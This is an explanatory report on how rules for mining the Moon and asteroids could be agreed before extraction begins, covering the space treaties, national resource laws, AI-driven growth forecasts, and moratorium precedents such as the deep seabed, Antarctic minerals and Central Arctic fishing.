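# How rules for space resources could be put in place before extraction starts

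## What are space resources, and what law already governs taking them?

Space resources are the non-living natural materials in outer space that someone could extract: water ice, metals, helium-3, and regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. The term as used here excludes orbits and radio frequencies, which have their own rules. Little law governs taking these materials. A 1967 treaty binds nearly all the states that fly in space but has no specific rules on mining. A 1979 treaty covers mining, but no state that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon is a party to it. A few countries have passed their own laws. Nobody yet extracts anything in space on a commercial scale, so governments can still agree on rules before an industry exists that might object to them.

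### What there is to take, and how far anyone has got

Water ice matters most in the near term. Crews could drink it, draw oxygen from it, or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket propellant, and mining it on the Moon would reduce how much they need to launch from Earth. Deposits are most likely near the lunar south pole, in craters that sunlight never reaches. Regolith could serve as building material and as shielding against radiation, and its minerals contain oxygen. Some asteroids are rich in iron, nickel and platinum-group metals. The solar wind has also left minute concentrations of helium-3, a light form of helium, in lunar soil. Helium-3 is used to cool quantum computers on Earth and might one day fuel fusion reactors.

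Ice and regolith are useful mainly to whoever runs a base in space, while platinum and helium-3 must sell for enough to cover the cost of bringing them to Earth. Demand for lunar ice therefore depends heavily on government base programmes, which are under way.

By December 2026, no one had taken more than samples from the Moon or the asteroids. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, two Chinese robotic missions returned less than four kilograms in total, and a NASA probe returned about 120 grams from an asteroid, all for science. China planned to take the next step in August 2026 by launching Chang'e 7. *Carrier rocket for China's Chang'e-7 lunar probe arrives at launch site* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a resource survey of the Moon's south pole among the mission's tasks, using an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a hopping craft. The target is Shackleton Crater, which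 is about 21 kilometres across. *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the Chinese space agency called off the launch, probably in part because of a typhoon, and that the probe will not fly before 2027. China and Russia still hope to start building a joint research station on the Moon in 2031.

The United States is buying transport to the Moon. *NASA selects three companies to land four new missions on Moon* (Xinhua, 2026) lists awards totalling about $590 million to Astrobotic, Firefly Aerospace and Intuitive Machines for four deliveries in late 2028. Each lander will carry the same three science instruments, none of which extracts anything. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA followed in November with contracts worth up to $10 billion to launch and deliver cargo for a base it wants to build by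 2032.

Private mining companies are smaller and earlier in their plans. Interlune, an American firm that wants to sell lunar helium-3, raised another $5 million in September 2026 and planned to send its first mineral-mapping mission to the Moon at the end of the year, according to a report on a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Interlune снова привлекла $5 млн на добычу гелия-3 на Луне*). The company no longer relies on helium-3 alone for income. In July, Interlune (2026) announced a wider partnership with the equipment maker Vermeer to build infrastructure for Moon bases, work that has a paying customer sooner than helium-3 does.

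AstroForge, which wants to mine platinum-group metals, plans to send its DeepSpace-2 craft to meet an asteroid in 2027. It advertises profit margins of about 85% on asteroid metal, compared with 7% for mines on Earth, but the 85% is a forecast, and the company has not yet reached an asteroid. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company intends to launch a mission that year that will run from start to finish without commands from the ground. If that works, the number of human controllers will no longer limit how many prospecting craft one company can run.

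### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic law is the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN space office's table *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UNOOSA, 2025). Malaysia ratified it that October.

Five articles of the Outer Space Treaty bear on mining. Article I requires states to explore and use space for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, and leaves all states free to do so and to enter any area of a celestial body. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars states from acquiring outer space or a celestial body by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its agencies and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise the companies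 and supervise them continuously. Article IX requires states to act with due regard for one another's interests, and to consult before starting an activity if they have reason to believe it could cause harmful interference with someone else's. Article XI commits states to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities, as far as is feasible and practicable.

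These are real duties, but they give a mining company little help in planning. The treaty does not contain the word "resource". It sets no limit on how much anyone may take and creates no body to decide between two operators who want the same crater. A state that consults under Article IX may go ahead even if the other side objects, and Article XI sets no deadline for reporting activities.

### Does taking count as appropriation?

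Lawyers have argued for decades over whether Article II rules out mining altogether.

On the permissive reading, Article II applies to places. No state may own the Moon, but ice that a machine has dug out and put in a tank no longer counts as part of the Moon. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, which no state owns but where fishers own what they catch. They add that Article I makes the use of space free to all, and that this freedom would be of little use without a right to keep what one uses. State practice also supports this reading. The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar samples they brought home as their own, other governments accepted this, and a few grains of the Soviet soil were sold at auction in New York in 1993.

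The restrictive reading relies on the last words of Article II, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Its supporters argue that if a state cannot acquire ground by using it, it can hardly acquire the same ground by removing it. They also argue that a company owns its ice only because some state's courts will uphold the title, so a state that grants title to pieces of the Moon is exercising the kind of authority over the Moon that it gave up in 1967. They cite the duty in Article I to act in the interests of all countries, and they regard a few hundred kilograms of scientific samples as a poor precedent for an industry.

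The permissive reading fits the treaty text better for removed material, and governments that have legislated on the point have adopted it. But it settles only who owns the ice after extraction, not who controls the pit, the plant beside it or the approach to both. An operator who works the only good deposit in a crater for twenty years keeps everyone else out without claiming to own the ground. That is hard to reconcile with Article II, which bars national appropriation by occupation, and Article I, which provides for free access. Since the best ice is probably in a small number of places, the first serious disputes are more likely to be over sites than over extracted material.

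### The Moon Agreement

Diplomats tried once to fill the gap, with the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, which covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and says that neither the surface, nor the subsurface, nor resources "in place" can become anyone's property. Scientific missions may remove samples and use local materials in amounts appropriate to support their work. Article 11(5) commits the parties to set up an international regime to govern exploitation when it is about to become feasible, and some lawyers read that commitment as a moratorium until the regime exists. The regime's purposes must include sharing the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries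 and for states that contributed to exploration.

Both sides of the dispute over Article II of the Outer Space Treaty cite the phrase "in place" in Article 11 of the Moon Agreement. Supporters of mining infer from it that resources stop being off limits once a machine has removed them. Opponents reply that in the same article the parties agree to create a regime for extraction, so the drafters cannot have thought that anyone was free to extract. Both inferences are reasonable, but they matter little for the many states that are not parties to the Moon Agreement. For the majority of members of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), the only applicable rules are those of the Outer Space Treaty, according to a 2019 UN working paper.

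The Moon Agreement had 17 parties at the start of 2025, including Australia, the Netherlands, Mexico, Pakistan and Türkiye. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Saudi Arabia, a party since 2012, gave notice on 5 January 2023, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. No state had withdrawn from any of the five UN space treaties before, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*.

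Observers have had to guess at the reason. Finnigan (2023), writing for the heritage group For All Moonkind, suggested that Article 11 and its controls on extraction may have prompted the withdrawal. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, linked it to the country's plans for a space industry and to the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for lunar activity that it had signed six months before giving notice. The timing fits both accounts, but Australia has kept its commitments to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords, so the timing does not prove that the two are incompatible.

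### National laws that recognise title

While the international text remained unchanged, several national legislatures adopted the permissive reading. Under a 2015 US statute, a US citizen who recovers a space resource may possess, own, transport, use and sell it, in accordance with the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not thereby claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017 with a law under which space resources can be owned, but a company must obtain ministerial authorisation before pursuing them. The United Arab Emirates provided for permits in a 2019 federal space law, which it has since replaced. Under Japan's 2021 act, an operator owns what it extracts in accordance with a government-approved plan, and the government publishes the plan's main points, including the location. Italy included provisions on space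 resources in a wider 2025 law on the space economy.

These laws give an investor title to the extracted material, enforceable in the courts of the country that granted it, but they cannot give exclusive rights to a site. Luxembourg could license one company and Japan another to work the same crater. Both licences would be valid at home, and neither company would have a duty under the other country's law to stay away. The two governments could rely only on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which provides for consultation. Only an agreement between states can resolve such a conflict, so it matters how these agreements take effect.

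### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which shows that it accepts the text and intends to move toward ratification. It then ratifies, often after a vote in its parliament, by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty. A state that did not sign in time can accede instead, which has the same effect as ratifying. Even a state that has ratified has no obligations under the treaty until it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified.

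The Moon Agreement shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force. The General Assembly adopted the text in December 1979, and it needed only five ratifications to enter into force thirty days later. Getting those five took four and a half years. The United Nations' official status record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists ratifications by the Philippines in May 1981, Uruguay and Chile that November, the Netherlands in February 1983 and Austria on 11 June 1984. The agreement entered into force on 11 July 1984. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified it.

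The Outer Space Treaty also needed five ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, but it was in force within nine months of signature because the great powers wanted it. Countries do not always ratify wholeheartedly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* records that Colombia attached a statement to its ratification, reaffirming that a segment of the geostationary orbit is part of Colombia. Parties may also leave the treaty on a year's notice, and an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

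Soft law consists of agreed principles or guidelines that states expect one another to follow but can disregard without breaking any legal obligation. Governments can adopt it without ratification, often quickly. The Artemis Accords are soft law and had 76 signatories by late September 2026, according to Dooren (2026) in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*. The draft principles on space resources now before COPUOS are also soft law, and Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, sees them as possible foundations for later law.

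Five instruments could constrain conduct before mining starts. They fall between a full treaty, which may arrive too late, and principles that nobody has to obey. An interim moratorium halts an activity by agreement until rules for it exist or until a set date. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a decision-making body and leaves specific limits to later treaties, called protocols. Provisional application is an agreement to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Sunset and adaptive clauses build change into a rule. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date or event unless the parties renew it, while an adaptive clause lets them alter it through review, adjustment or a measured threshold without negotiating a new treaty. A registry of claims is a public record of who intends to work where. It may only give notice, or it may also confer a priority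 right, which is a time-limited right to search for or extract resources at a site ahead of others without owning the site.

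## Why set rules before extraction starts, and how much time might there be?

The case for setting rules before extraction starts is mostly political. States that cannot tell who will lead may agree to terms that the eventual leader would refuse, and companies do not yet have mines to defend. Waiting for a few years of mining would let governments base their rules on facts, since nobody yet knows how much ice the lunar craters hold or what it would cost to dig out. How urgent the rules are depends on how soon large-scale extraction could begin, and forecasts made in 2026 differ on that by a decade or more.

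### Bargaining before anyone has won

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper about very rapid progress in AI, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the political argument with a numerical example. They consider how the United States and China might divide power once one of them has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They suggest that each country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling 100%. Both could therefore agree in advance to share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. The same reasoning applies to the Moon and the asteroids, though the example is not specifically about space.

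A guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of everything give the same share on average, so a government that cared only about the average would be indifferent. It would prefer the guarantee only if returns diminish, meaning that the first slice of resources is worth more than a later slice of the same size. If, for illustration, the value of a share is its square root, on a scale where owning everything is worth 1, then the guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 and the 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A government with these preferences would choose any guaranteed share above 4% over the gamble, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

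Under the same assumption, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as a race goes on and the winner becomes clearer. A side with probability *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share above *p*², and its only rival will accept anything above (1 − *p*)². That leaves 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total to bargain over, which is half at even odds, 32% when one side has an 80% chance of winning, less than 10% when it has a 95% chance, and zero when the winner is certain.

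The argument can fail in several ways. If each side thinks its own chance of winning is above about 71%, their minimum demands add up to more than the whole, so no split satisfies both. Rivals in a race are often that confident. A government may also value resources for the security they bring. A 20% share could then be worth very little if a rival holds 80%, and returns may not diminish at all. The deal is also worthless if the winner can abandon it.

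The Outer Space Treaty offers some support for this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, when both were trying to land people on the Moon and neither had succeeded. Each gave up any claim to sovereignty there two and a half years before the first landing. They had other reasons to sign, including a wish to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, so the case is suggestive at best. The Moon Agreement, which gives special consideration to developing countries, is less encouraging, because most of those countries had almost no prospect of mining the Moon themselves. By the arithmetic above, a side with almost no chance of winning has almost nothing to trade. Bargaining under uncertainty is therefore a better argument for a deal between the United States and China than for one that gives every country a share.

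In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) expect restrictions to be much easier to adopt early and in principle than after vested and competing interests have formed around shrinking opportunities. They point to climate change, where governments began late and the results have not been encouraging. Writers who value untouched worlds for their own sake also favor acting early. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews several of their proposals, which use the Antarctic Treaty and the US Wilderness Act as precedents and would protect extraterrestrial sites while there is still little human activity there.

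### MacAskill's case for delay

MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and proposes delaying widespread extraction itself. He worries that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make the lead permanent by taking unowned resources in the solar system and outgrowing everyone else, without needing to attack anyone.

The size of the potential gain makes this plausible. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. Sunlight is not a space resource in the sense used here, but anyone who wanted to capture much of it would have to build an enormous area of collectors out of material from the Moon, the asteroids or some other body. MacAskill also looks beyond the solar system, where nearly all the resources that anyone could ever use are located.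 Whoever decides how to divide those resources may settle the matter for an extremely long time.

No current plan for the Moon comes near this scale. A plant that makes rocket propellant from polar ice would not let its owner dominate the world economy, so preventing domination is no obvious reason to stop it. But the rules for small projects could set a precedent for much larger ones. MacAskill wants norms for small-scale uses that would still give good results if those uses became vast, and he thinks allocation is currently likely to follow "seizers keepers". The restrictions he has in mind include bans on using certain types or quantities of resources, a requirement for multilateral approval, or merely shared norms. Some would be temporary or would start only at a set trigger.

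MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a world with superintelligence could solve many problems for itself, but they make an exception for space. Treaties take years to negotiate, and cleverer advisers would not necessarily shorten that by much. Norms can also last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly sixty years with hardly any change. They think a delay would be useful partly because it would give people time to take better advice before doing anything irreversible.

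MacAskill says his proposals are not deeply vetted and expects many of them to be mistaken. He also thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. He suspects that officials do not take the subject seriously because they consider very rapid expansion into space within ten to thirty years extremely unlikely. If they change their minds, there may be only a few years left before the expansion begins.

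### What early rules can get wrong

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation sympathetic to early work on the subject, sets out the objections to it in *Space governance*. Later decisions may override whatever governments agree now, and this becomes more likely the further away large-scale activity is. Powerful AI might change the political order so much that early agreements no longer matter. Governments could also lock in a worse framework than they would have written with more knowledge. Locking in a bad framework seems the more serious danger, because a rule that is later overridden has mostly just wasted the time spent writing it.

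Rules can also affect investment. 80,000 Hours warns that states would have little or no incentive to extract resources if they had to share everything they extracted. But it also thinks that having no clear rules could encourage a reckless race, and it is open to rules for distributing especially large windfalls. Luxembourg wrote its space resources law to attract companies. So whether rules deter or attract investors depends more on their content than on when they are set. While profits are only forecasts, it is hard to estimate how much sharing investors would accept.

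The Moon Agreement is the standard example of a rule that came early and went unused. Nobody had a mine to protect in 1979, but the biggest space powers still stayed out, so the absence of vested interests was evidently not enough to bring them in. A participant in the online *Better Futures Discussion Thread* with Moorhouse went further, arguing that there have been few space treaties, that a great power with a decisive advantage would not care about them, and that state or corporate interests could easily override any that passed.

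These objections apply more to some rules than to others. Nobody can set a sensible annual quota for lunar ice without knowing how much there is. But governments don't need a survey to know that two operators may want the same crater, so they could already agree on who has to notify whom and how far apart the machines should stay. The draft principles at COPUOS would be easier to correct than a treaty, though 80,000 Hours calls the working group slow-moving. Whether it finishes in time depends on how soon companies start extracting.

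### How fast industry could grow

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more factories and robots with little human labour. At present a new factory needs people to staff it, so the supply of workers limits how fast production can grow. If machines could do the work, their output could go into making more machines, and growth would compound.

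In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson describes three phases to MacAskill. AI first directs human workers, then come autonomous replicators, which are machines that can build copies of themselves, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. The two discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would impose. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious about early growth. From current rates of building factories and robots, they estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months. Their case for doubling in days or weeks is that some living things copy themselves that quickly, which is stronger evidence of what physics allows than of what engineers could do soon.

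The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimated that if robots did all the labour and nearly all output went into new capacity, an economy with those inputs could double about every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every twenty months.

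Binder assumes no new technology beyond AGI, which he defines as AI able to do the work humans do at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he judged that current systems were not close to it. His yearly figure also describes a machine economy that is already running. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools for making them, so total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two more.

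Several other bottlenecks constrain growth less than they appear to. Binder argues that if one task in twenty still needs a human, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even steep rises in the cost of ore would do little to slow growth.

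Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. The humanoid trend starts from almost nothing, so the slower growth in robotic arms is a better guide. Sudden demand, as in the Second World War or for drones after the invasion of Ukraine, has made comparable industries grow 1.4 to 2.2 times faster. Epoch's estimate assumes ordinary human managers and factory workers throughout, so it describes what could happen before any industrial explosion.

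Such an economy would not need the Moon or the asteroids at first. Binder finds that the Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity could use a hundred times as much energy as it does now by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. A hundredfold increase is nearly seven doublings, which would take about seven years at the fastest growth rate Binder considers. Heat would eventually become a problem. If fusion plants gave off half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, but that is about 5,000 times present energy use, which would take another five or six doublings to reach. Someone could go to space much sooner because of rivalry. In a machine economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, and the leader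 might well use some spare capacity to occupy the best sites.

None of these estimates was made for a space industry, and getting machines into space also takes time. Launch prices have fallen from roughly $50,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. But cheaper launches do not shorten the trip to an asteroid, and until machines in space can build most of their own parts, every expansion will have to wait for parts to be delivered.

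### How soon it could start

The strongest doubts concern people and organisations. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

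Two of the three, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had earlier argued for treating AI like electricity or the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which is small next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. On regulation, he expects that some country would always allow the robots because the profits would be so large.

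Medicine is probably a poor guide to mining in space. Asteroid mining involves no patients or neighbours, and a mining company needs authorisation from its own government, which may be keen to have the industry. The institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow things down mainly at the earlier stage, on Earth, where factories need land, permits and grid connections. Their argument is less reassuring than it first seems, because treaty-making also depends on human organisation. If institutions are slow in general, both extraction and the rules will come later.

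Forecasts of how long it would take AI to do all this became much shorter in 2026. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. His main reason was mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research is similar, because much of it consists of well-defined problems whose results a machine can test. Industry is less like that, because a flaw in a smelter or an excavator may take months to show up.

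Two weeks later, Patel recorded *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between two researchers who disagree about the timing. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off an explosion in its own development within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion in that period above 50%. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even the lower probability is high enough to need a plan.

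If Patel is right about 2030, and Binder is right that total output would then take several years to double, an industrial explosion would be well under way by the late 2030s. If Erdil's median is right instead, that would happen in the 2040s, and it could happen later still if institutions are as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

### One-eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan, an astronomer and a philosopher, ask when the resources would run out. They propose that, as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose one-eighth because people tend not to notice that an exponential process is nearing its limit until about three doublings remain, and three doublings would take total use from an eighth to a quarter, then to a half, then to everything.

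One calculation uses iron as an example. The main asteroid belt holds about a billion billion tonnes of it, and one-eighth of that is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves. Iron use has doubled about every twenty years since the start of the Industrial Revolution, or grown 3.5% annually. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so humanity would reach the one-eighth limit in 400 years. Three more doublings, or 60 years, would use up the rest.

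The 400-year figure in effect starts from a space industry that already uses as much iron as the Earth's mines produce now, roughly two billion tonnes of ore a year. Production in space is currently zero. Starting from a million tonnes a year would add about eleven doublings, which would take 220 years at the historical rate but only eleven years if output doubled every year.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Twenty doublings, to reach one-eighth | Three doublings, to use up the rest |
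|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 700 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 146 years | 22 years |
| 41% | 2 years | 40 years | 6 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |

The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that Binder's rate for a machine economy on Earth continues for decades in the asteroid belt, where distance alone would probably slow growth. More distant supplies would add little time. By Elvis and Milligan's estimate, the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much material as the main belt, enough for a little over three more doublings. The comets of the Oort cloud, further out, would add another four. But material from the Oort cloud would take decades to arrive, so an industry could not rely on it to double output every year.

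Even so, the row shows that a fixed fraction gives a fixed number of doublings as warning, not a fixed number of years. Elvis and Milligan chose three doublings with familiar growth rates in mind. At those rates, three doublings would take 60 years, which seemed enough time to move to an economy that needs no new resources. With yearly doubling, the warning would be three years, less time than the Moon Agreement took to enter into force. Twelve years of warning would then require a limit of 1/4,096 of the total, but Elvis and Milligan reject even a sixteenth because small errors in the growth rate would make the predicted date too inaccurate. With growth that fast, governments would have to settle what happens at the limit long before anyone came near it.

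Applying the limit also requires knowing what the solar system contains. Elvis and Milligan want a scientific inventory finished within a tenth of the time available, which is about 40 years at 3.5% annual growth or two years at yearly doubling. When they wrote, the world was launching some 15 planetary missions a decade. At that rate, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

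The solar system's total stock is the wrong measure for the first disputes over sites, though, because a company could strip every icy crater at the lunar south pole without using a noticeable fraction of one-eighth of the solar system's resources. Elvis and Milligan allow for this by treating one-eighth as an upper limit and leaving room for stronger protection of unusual places. The polar craters are a strong candidate for such protection. The time left to agree on them hardly depends on AI, since the American and the Chinese-Russian bases are both planned for the early 2030s.

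## Can a moratorium hold until rules are agreed?

The simplest way to keep the polar craters intact while governments negotiate is to agree not to mine them yet. Governments have tried similar freezes on Earth for the deep seabed, Antarctica and the high seas of the Arctic, and no one has yet mined or fished commercially under any of them. This is limited evidence that a freeze on mining the craters would hold, because no company had a clearly profitable project to give up. The seabed freeze may also end soon, since the United States is preparing to license mining there on its own authority.

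### What a moratorium has to settle

A ban can cover extraction alone, or prospecting and claims as well. Prospecting gives governments the facts they need to write sensible rules, but a company that pays for a survey then has an investment to protect. If the ban doesn't cover claims, a company could obey it and use the time to claim the best sites.

Moratoria usually exempt science. It is harder to decide whether to exempt small-scale use on site, such as a crew melting ice to drink. In 1976, during the Moon Agreement negotiations, Italy proposed exempting such use. *Governance of Space Resources Activities* (Osada, 2022) describes the Italian working paper, under which states could freely use lunar resources for exploration but could bring them to Earth only under an international regime. That rule would hold back a company selling helium-3 to laboratories on Earth. It might do little to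 limit ice extraction, because a company could turn the ice into propellant and sell it on the Moon.

If a moratorium lasts until rules are agreed, anyone who prefers the freeze has a reason to stall the talks, but if it ends on a set date, anyone who wants to mine can wait for it to expire without agreeing to rules.

Someone must also be able to detect a breach. A large excavation on the Moon would be hard to hide, because cameras in lunar orbit can pick out objects a metre or two across, even in craters that sunlight never reaches. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty also lets other parties to the treaty visit stations and equipment on the Moon, on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice. Photographs would show the size of a pit, but inspectors would need the operator's records to learn how much water a plant had made. Nobody routinely watches asteroids from close by, so other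 governments would depend largely on what the operator and its home regulator told them.

### The seabed resolution of 1969

In the 1960s, companies became interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. On 15 December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared in resolution 2574 D that states and persons were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed. It also declared that no claim to any part of that seabed would be recognised. The resolution had no end date and assigned nobody to monitor compliance.

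The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), gives the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Two weeks earlier, a committee had approved the draft by 52 to 27, with 35 abstentions. The American law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969) sent colleagues the UN press release on the committee's meeting and remarked on the split between developed and developing countries.

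According to the press release, the US delegate predicted that a moratorium would in practice encourage exploitation and wider claims to national jurisdiction. Britain and Japan objected that nobody had defined the area it covered. Norway, speaking also for Denmark and Iceland, thought it could push countries into making new claims, and Canada had a similar worry. Malta opposed it mainly because it would penalise states that had not yet claimed anything beyond their own waters. Unlike the other industrial states, Sweden supported the draft.

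The objection about the undefined area was sound, because a coastal state could take seabed out of the moratorium by extending its own jurisdiction. Many did so in the 1970s, although several Latin American countries had started extending theirs long before the resolution. A lunar moratorium would not have this gap, because the Moon has no coastal states, but it would have a different one unless the parties agreed where scientific sampling ends and extraction begins.

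The resolution also had little legal force. General Assembly resolutions of this type are recommendations, even when worded as obligations, and the states most able to mine had opposed this one. Governments were evidently much more willing to accept principles than a halt to mining. A year later, the UN General Assembly (1970) adopted a declaration of principles for the seabed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration called the seabed the common heritage of mankind but did not repeat the explicit ban.

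Mining consortia kept testing equipment, and in the late 1970s they lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. Industrial states then passed their own laws. The United States adopted the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, to apply until a treaty bound it, and West Germany legislated the same year. Britain and France followed in 1981, the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982, and Italy in 1985. The American and British laws allowed no commercial recovery before 1988, so both governments, which had rejected the UN moratorium, still imposed a shorter one on their own companies.

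States adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, along with special terms for "pioneer investors" who had already spent money on exploration. The convention entered into force in 1994 and provided the regime that the resolution had called for. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially in the 25 years since the resolution. Weak metal prices and the cost of lifting nodules from several kilometres down explain this better than the resolution does, since the likely miners had voted against it.

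### Antarctic minerals

The freeze on mining in Antarctica also began without a treaty. In 1977 the thirteen governments that then made decisions under the Antarctic Treaty urged their nationals, and other states, not to explore for minerals or extract them while talks on a minerals regime made progress. These governments had the stations, the ships and the territorial claims, so they would have to exercise the restraint they were calling for.

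The Antarctic Treaty states finished the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in 1988. It would have allowed mining in areas that a new commission agreed by consensus to open. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska made the risks of industry in cold seas much easier to picture. Later that year Australia and France turned against the convention and called for a ban on mining. The convention could not enter into force without the states that claim Antarctic territory, including Australia and France, and no state ratified it.

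The voluntary restraint continued after the convention failed. In 1991 the treaty states signed the Madrid Protocol, whose Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The protocol entered into force in January 1998, twenty-one years after the original call for restraint, and there has been no mining in Antarctica.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty may call a conference to review the protocol. Even then, the ban stays unless a binding regime for mining is in force to replace it. A party may leave the protocol only if the conference adopts an amendment that has not entered into force within three years, and its withdrawal takes effect two years after it gives notice.

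Several things made it easy for governments to hold off on mining in Antarctica. Ice covers nearly all of the continent, and nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of extracting. They could inspect one another's stations at any time. The dispute over territory helped too, because a company with a permit from one claimant could not expect the others to respect it.

In the Antarctic case, the governments asked in 1977 for a pause on mining until they had rules for it, and fourteen years later they agreed on a ban. A mining company asked to accept a pause on the Moon could reasonably fear the same result.

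### Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean

The Arctic agreement on fishing is the best model of a deliberately temporary moratorium. As the sea ice retreated, 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas around the North Pole began to open to fishing boats, and nobody knew what stocks were there. In 2015 the five coastal states, Canada, Denmark (for Greenland), Norway, Russia and the United States, declared that they would keep their own fleets out for the time being. They then negotiated with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union, which were the most likely to send boats from further away.

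All ten signed a treaty in October 2018, and it entered into force in June 2021 after all had ratified it. A party may let its vessels fish there commercially only under conservation measures from a regional fisheries body or interim measures that the parties adopt. Scientific work continues under a joint research programme, and the parties may also permit limited exploratory fishing.

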